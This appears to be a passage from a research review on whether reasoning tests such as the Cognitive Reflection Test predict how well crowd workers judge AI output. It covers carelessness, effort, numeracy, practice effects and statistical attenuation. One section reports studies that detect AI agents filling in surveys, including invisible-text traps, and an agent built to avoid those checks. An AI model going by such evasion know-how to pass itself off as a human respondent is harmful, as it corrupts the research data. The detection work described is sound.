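Zorowitz and colleagues, who studied psychiatric symptoms, show that carelessness can create a false link when random answers produce an unusual score. Most people report few symptoms, so someone who ticks boxes at random appears unwell. The same person does badly on a learning task, so symptoms seem to go with poor learning. In a simulation with 15% careless participants, this produced a correlation of −.31. When the researchers made symptoms more common, so that random ticking gave an ordinary score, the correlation was −.01. Collecting more data makes the false correlation more likely to reach significance.

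The CRT resembles the first case. Someone who types random numbers will score about zero, which is 1.1 standard deviations below the average in Frederick's original sample.

The usual checks would miss many careless people. Of 49 online studies that Zorowitz and colleagues reviewed, 80% checked for carelessness on the task, but only 39% checked the questionnaires. In their own data, 7% of participants did no better than chance on the task. Excluding people for poor task performance removed the false correlations less effectively than excluding those who failed the questionnaire checks. A developer who puts gold questions in the labelling task but not in the aptitude test could likewise miss people who take the test carelessly.

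Carelessness can also hide a link. When Ertuna and colleagues removed the students who had missed the instruction, their scale's correlations with related attitudes became slightly stronger. Whether careless answers strengthen or weaken a correlation depends on where random answers fall compared with everyone else's. In Vercammen and colleagues' study, people averaged only 36% on the belief-bias syllogisms, while random clicking would have scored 50%. Random clickers would have combined low CRT scores with above-average syllogism scores, which would have weakened the correlation of .56. Random clicking therefore can't explain that correlation, but it might be explained by people who read each question and accepted the first answer that came to mind.

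Carelessness is harder to rule out in the Houston experiment, because most of the low scorers' errors came from changing their verdicts between rounds, which inattentive people would also do.

Attention checks do not remove people at random. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compares 919 participants who met every criterion with 33 who failed a set of three simple checks by needing at least four attempts at one check or seven in total. The two groups differed significantly on eight of ten questionnaires, including conscientiousness, self-control and impulsivity. Some of this difference may not be real, since people who didn't read the checks may not have read the questionnaires either. If it is real, evaluators who have passed such checks are already more conscientious than the public, so a further test would add less.

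Sarna, Dar and Mazor argue in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health* that some people simply prefer one end of a rating scale, and carry this habit from questionnaires to ratings of confidence. This could explain why Nahar and colleagues found that people with a higher need for cognition were more confident about every type of chatbot answer, including those on which they were no more accurate.

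### Trying harder

Most people read the questions, but some try harder than others. If low test scores mainly reflected a lack of effort, paying people more should raise their scores.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether larger rewards improve performance, using 1,236 university students in a Nairobi laboratory. Some could earn a bonus of up to $1.30 and others up to $130, which was more than their typical monthly income. Students offered the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on the problems. Their CRT scores were only about 0.20 standard deviations higher, and they did not do significantly better on the other five tasks, which included versions of the Wason card problem and the disease-test problem. Even with $130 at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%. The team had also asked 68 researchers and economics students to predict the results, and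 they expected performance to improve by 25% on average.

Among people who are already paying attention, low scores on rationality tests are mostly not due to a lack of effort. The experiment is weaker evidence about people who work at home and barely read the questions, because its participants were in a laboratory and took about as long with no bonus as with the small one.

### Reflection or arithmetic

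CRT questions are also arithmetic problems. A correlation between CRT scores and good judgement could therefore mean that numerate people judge better, whether or not they are reflective.

Meyer and colleagues addressed this in an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by researchers who disagree. The team included Frederick as well as Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, who had argued in 2020 that the CRT was only a maths test. They gave people eight CRT items and eight maths questions of similar difficulty from the Graduate Record Examination, a US test for graduate school applicants. The maths questions had no tempting wrong answer.

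Scores on the CRT and the maths questions correlated at .75, or .88 after correction for unreliability, so people who did well on one usually did well on the other. But if the CRT were only a maths test, the maths questions should have predicted the other outcomes as well as the CRT did. The table shows how much each outcome differed, in standard deviations, between people who scored one standard deviation apart on one test but the same on the other.

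| Outcome | Maths questions | CRT |
|---|---|---|
| Basic numeracy | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Beliefs, such as rejecting the paranormal | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Choices about delay and risk | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Trick questions that need little or no maths | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The researchers then told participants which answers were wrong and let them try again. The revised CRT scores correlated more with maths skill and less with performance on the trick questions. This fits the idea that the original scores partly measure whether people check their answers without being prompted. However, the average score rose only from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, which means people corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes. Unless they put little effort into the second attempt, haste can't have been the only problem.

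Researchers still disagree about why the CRT is predictive. Meyer and colleagues cite seven papers that attribute its predictive power to its mathematical content, including a 2022 meta-analysis by Otero, Salgado and Moscoso. Meyer and colleagues also acknowledge that their own strongest claims rely heavily on corrections for unreliability. None of the outcomes they studied involved judging someone else's answers.

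Some of the strongest evidence for the arithmetic explanation is that numeracy was a better predictor than the CRT in the evaluator studies by Roozenbeek, Recchia and their colleagues. However, the CRT predicted success on Vercammen and colleagues' belief-bias syllogisms, which need no arithmetic.

If the CRT mainly measures arithmetic, these results may not generalise to tasks that don't involve calculation. The test may help developers select people to check calculations, but there is less reason to expect it to identify people who can spot a weak argument.

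### People who have seen the questions

The original CRT questions are well known, and experienced crowd workers may remember the answers. These workers may also be better at labelling because they have done more of it. If both are true, experience would produce a correlation between CRT scores and feedback quality.

*Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* replaced the original CRT with a newer version in its second study because so many people knew the old one. The newer version is now familiar too. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave it to 471 people on Prolific. Depending on the question, 41% to 75% said they had seen it before. People gave the tempting wrong answer 16% of the time when they remembered a question and 34% of the time when they did not.

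That gap probably exaggerates the effect of having seen a question before. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, tracked 14,053 Mechanical Turk workers who took the original test up to 25 times. Workers who remembered seeing the test scored 0.83 of a question higher than those who didn't, but the same person's score rose by only 0.024 of a question with each exposure. People who can solve the problems are more likely to remember them, so those who report having seen the test tend to be better at it already.

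Workers' scores were very stable when they retook the test. They again missed 90% of the questions they had missed before and solved 95% of those they had solved. Their latest scores were also as good as their first scores at predicting other results, including self-reported scores on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and performance on Raven's puzzles and a conjunction problem. Only people who kept spending time on the questions improved. Meyer, Zhou and Frederick argue that someone curious and patient enough to look up the solution and remember it may be showing the qualities the test is meant to measure.

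This is reassuring for research surveys, where nothing depends on the score. Workers usually received no feedback and had little reason to learn the answers. If a CRT score decided who got a well-paid job, applicants would have a strong reason to share an answer key, and even those with little curiosity could copy it.

The study gives some support to the practice explanation, because workers who took part more often scored higher even on their first recorded attempt. If frequent workers are also more practised at labelling, some of the correlation between CRT scores and label quality could come from experience. Researchers could check this by recording how many similar jobs each worker has done.

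### Answers from a chatbot

A chatbot can solve the questions for applicants, so they no longer need an answer key. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) found that GPT-4 solved 96% of new CRT-style problems, while people solved 38%. Of the 500 people they recruited on Prolific, 45 admitted to using a language model or other outside help.

In November 2026, Weatherhead and colleagues reported a more extreme result after asking language models to answer two CRTs in the role of particular people, some of whom were supposed to be unreflective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question correctly in every role, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave only one tempting wrong answer in 2,400 responses. Other models did make such errors in character. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer on the public test about as often as people would if they had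 never seen it. A perfect score may therefore be suspicious, since only 8% of people got one on the researchers' newly assembled test, but an imperfect score doesn't prove that a person took the test.

How often online workers use AI varies greatly by platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues looked for signs that software had completed a survey, such as unnaturally even typing or answers that followed instructions in invisible text. They flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% of those recruited through Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some of those flagged may have been people who pasted in text, and the tests may miss people who get an answer from a chatbot and type it themselves.

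In surveys of 250 people in mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected chatbot use in under 10% of written answers on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm these suspicions, but every participant had an approval rate above 98%, so a high approval rate does not guarantee that a participant won't use AI. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, recorded 45% of participants copying or pasting in a pilot study on Prolific. One answer included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", but some of the participants who copied or pasted may not have used AI.

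These studies don't measure cheating on aptitude tests, which may be harder to detect. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* that people could tell whether a person or an AI wrote a survey answer 76% of the time. A CRT answer is usually a single number, which looks the same whoever worked it out. A developer would have to supervise the test or rely on other evidence, such as keystrokes or switching between browser tabs.

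Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use chatbots and suspected none of them of doing so. But Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a language model despite being asked not to. In Xu and Malkin's study, blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but made the data worse.

Zhang and colleagues think that sophisticated cheating is unlikely in surveys because it doesn't pay. One agent, built by someone who knew all their tests, avoided detection but cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. A screening test that leads to weeks of paid work would make the same expense worthwhile.

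Workers' use of AI can create a correlation between test scores and feedback quality or weaken an existing one. Suppose 20% of workers use a chatbot to get full marks on the three-question CRT, and the rest answer it themselves and score like Frederick's participants. If the 20% also let the chatbot do the judging, and this makes them one standard deviation more accurate than the other workers, a correlation of about .22 appears even if CRT scores are unrelated to accuracy among those other workers. If the 20% use the chatbot only for the test, and the true correlation among the other workers is .30, the correlation across all workers falls to about .22. A researcher who found .22 could not tell these two cases apart without knowing who had used AI.

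Much of the evidence on test scores and judgement predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so chatbot use cannot explain the results of Roitero, Vercammen or Hettiachchi and their colleagues. But a developer who gives the same tests online today may not get the same correlations.

### Links that studies miss

A weak correlation may also understate the real one, because both measures are noisy. The expected loss depends on how reliable they are:

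observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of accuracy score)

If the true correlation is .30 and the two measures have reliabilities of .6 and .5, the observed correlation will be about .30 × √0.30, or .16. These are not pessimistic assumptions. Suppose evaluators' long-run accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each person would have to judge 20 items for the accuracy scores to reach a reliability of .5. With only four items, as in Recchia and colleagues' first study, the reliability would be about .17.

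Short reasoning tests can also be noisy. Weatherhead and colleagues' two four-question CRTs correlated at only .36 in people. If the tests were interchangeable measures of the same trait, each would have a reliability of about .36, and a true correlation of .30 between that trait and accuracy would appear as .18, even if accuracy were measured perfectly. The actual reliability may be higher, since the two tests differed in difficulty and may not measure exactly the same thing.

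A correlation also shrinks when the participants are alike. Researchers call this range restriction. If u is the spread of ability in the sample divided by the spread in the population, then:

restricted r = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If the population correlation is .30 and the evaluators' scores have 0.6 times the population's spread (r = .30, u = 0.6), the observed correlation is 0.18/0.97, or about .19. A spread this narrow could easily occur in a study of evaluators who all have degrees or have already passed a hiring test. The lower figure is the right one for a company choosing among its current evaluators, but it understates how well the test could predict feedback quality in a more varied group of applicants. Combining very different groups raises the correlation instead. If the spread were 1.5 times the population's, .30 would rise to .43.

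Noise and range restriction compound each other, because a test is less reliable among people of similar ability. With the same figures for both, a true correlation of .30 would appear as only about .08.

Researchers need large samples to detect correlations this small. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the approximate number of people is:

n = 3 + (2.80 / arctanh(r))²

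The function arctanh puts correlations on a scale where sampling error is roughly bell-shaped. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. Detecting a correlation of .30 requires about 85 people, .15 about 350, and .08 more than 1,200.

With ten people, as in Houston, a researcher would detect a true correlation of .30 only about 13% of the time. The observed correlation would have to be at least .63 to reach significance, more than twice the true value. Significant correlations in very small studies therefore tend to be too large, and a nonsignificant result is only weak evidence that there is no link.

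### The main studies compared

In the table, "overlap" means that the test and the task required similar skills, and "effort" means that differences in diligence could explain part of the result. The last column lists only the most important problems.

| Study | Sample | Test | Judging task | Effect size | Confounds left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsagheer and colleagues | 10 people with degrees | Rationality problems | Marking GPT-4's answers to rationality problems | 92% against 66% accuracy | Overlap, effort, AI assistance |
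| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 on Prolific | Numeracy, newer CRT | Answering specialist questions with GPT-3.5's help | r = .25 for numeracy; none detected for CRT | Education, effort, noisy accuracy scores |
| Nahar and colleagues | 560 in the US | Need for cognition | Rating the accuracy of chatbot answers | r ≈ .10 for major errors; none detected for minor ones | Rating habits, effort |
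| Chein and colleagues | 194 young adults | Raven's puzzles | Telling human writing from ChatGPT's | r ≈ .30 | Effort, experience of AI writing |
| Roitero and colleagues | About 600 on Mechanical Turk | CRT | Rating political statements | r = .154 | Arithmetic skill, practice, remaining carelessness |
| Draws and colleagues | 302 crowd workers | CRT | Rating the same statements | r ≈ −.08, not significant | Noisy scores, limited power |
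| Roozenbeek and colleagues | 2,622 on Prolific | CRT, numeracy, open-mindedness | Rating headlines | r = .15, .25 and .43 | Effort, subject knowledge |
| Sultan and colleagues | 11,561 in 31 experiments | CRT | Judging headlines true or false | d′ higher by 0.66 per two standard deviations | Arithmetic skill, effort, open-mindedness |
| Samimi and colleagues | 154 crowd workers | Vocabulary | Judging whether web pages are relevant | r = .32 | Effort, noisy accuracy scores |
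| Goncalves and colleagues | 24 in a laboratory | Visual and language tests | Eight crowd tasks | r = .89 for averages; .35 for predicting single tasks | Overlap, fluency in English |
| Hettiachchi and colleagues, *CrowdCog* | 574 on Mechanical Turk | Executive function | Four labelling tasks | Accuracy 1 to 25 points above baseline | Effort, persistence |
| Vercammen and colleagues | 95 in the UK and US | CRT | Solving belief-bias syllogisms | r = .56 | Overlap, unwillingness to think twice |
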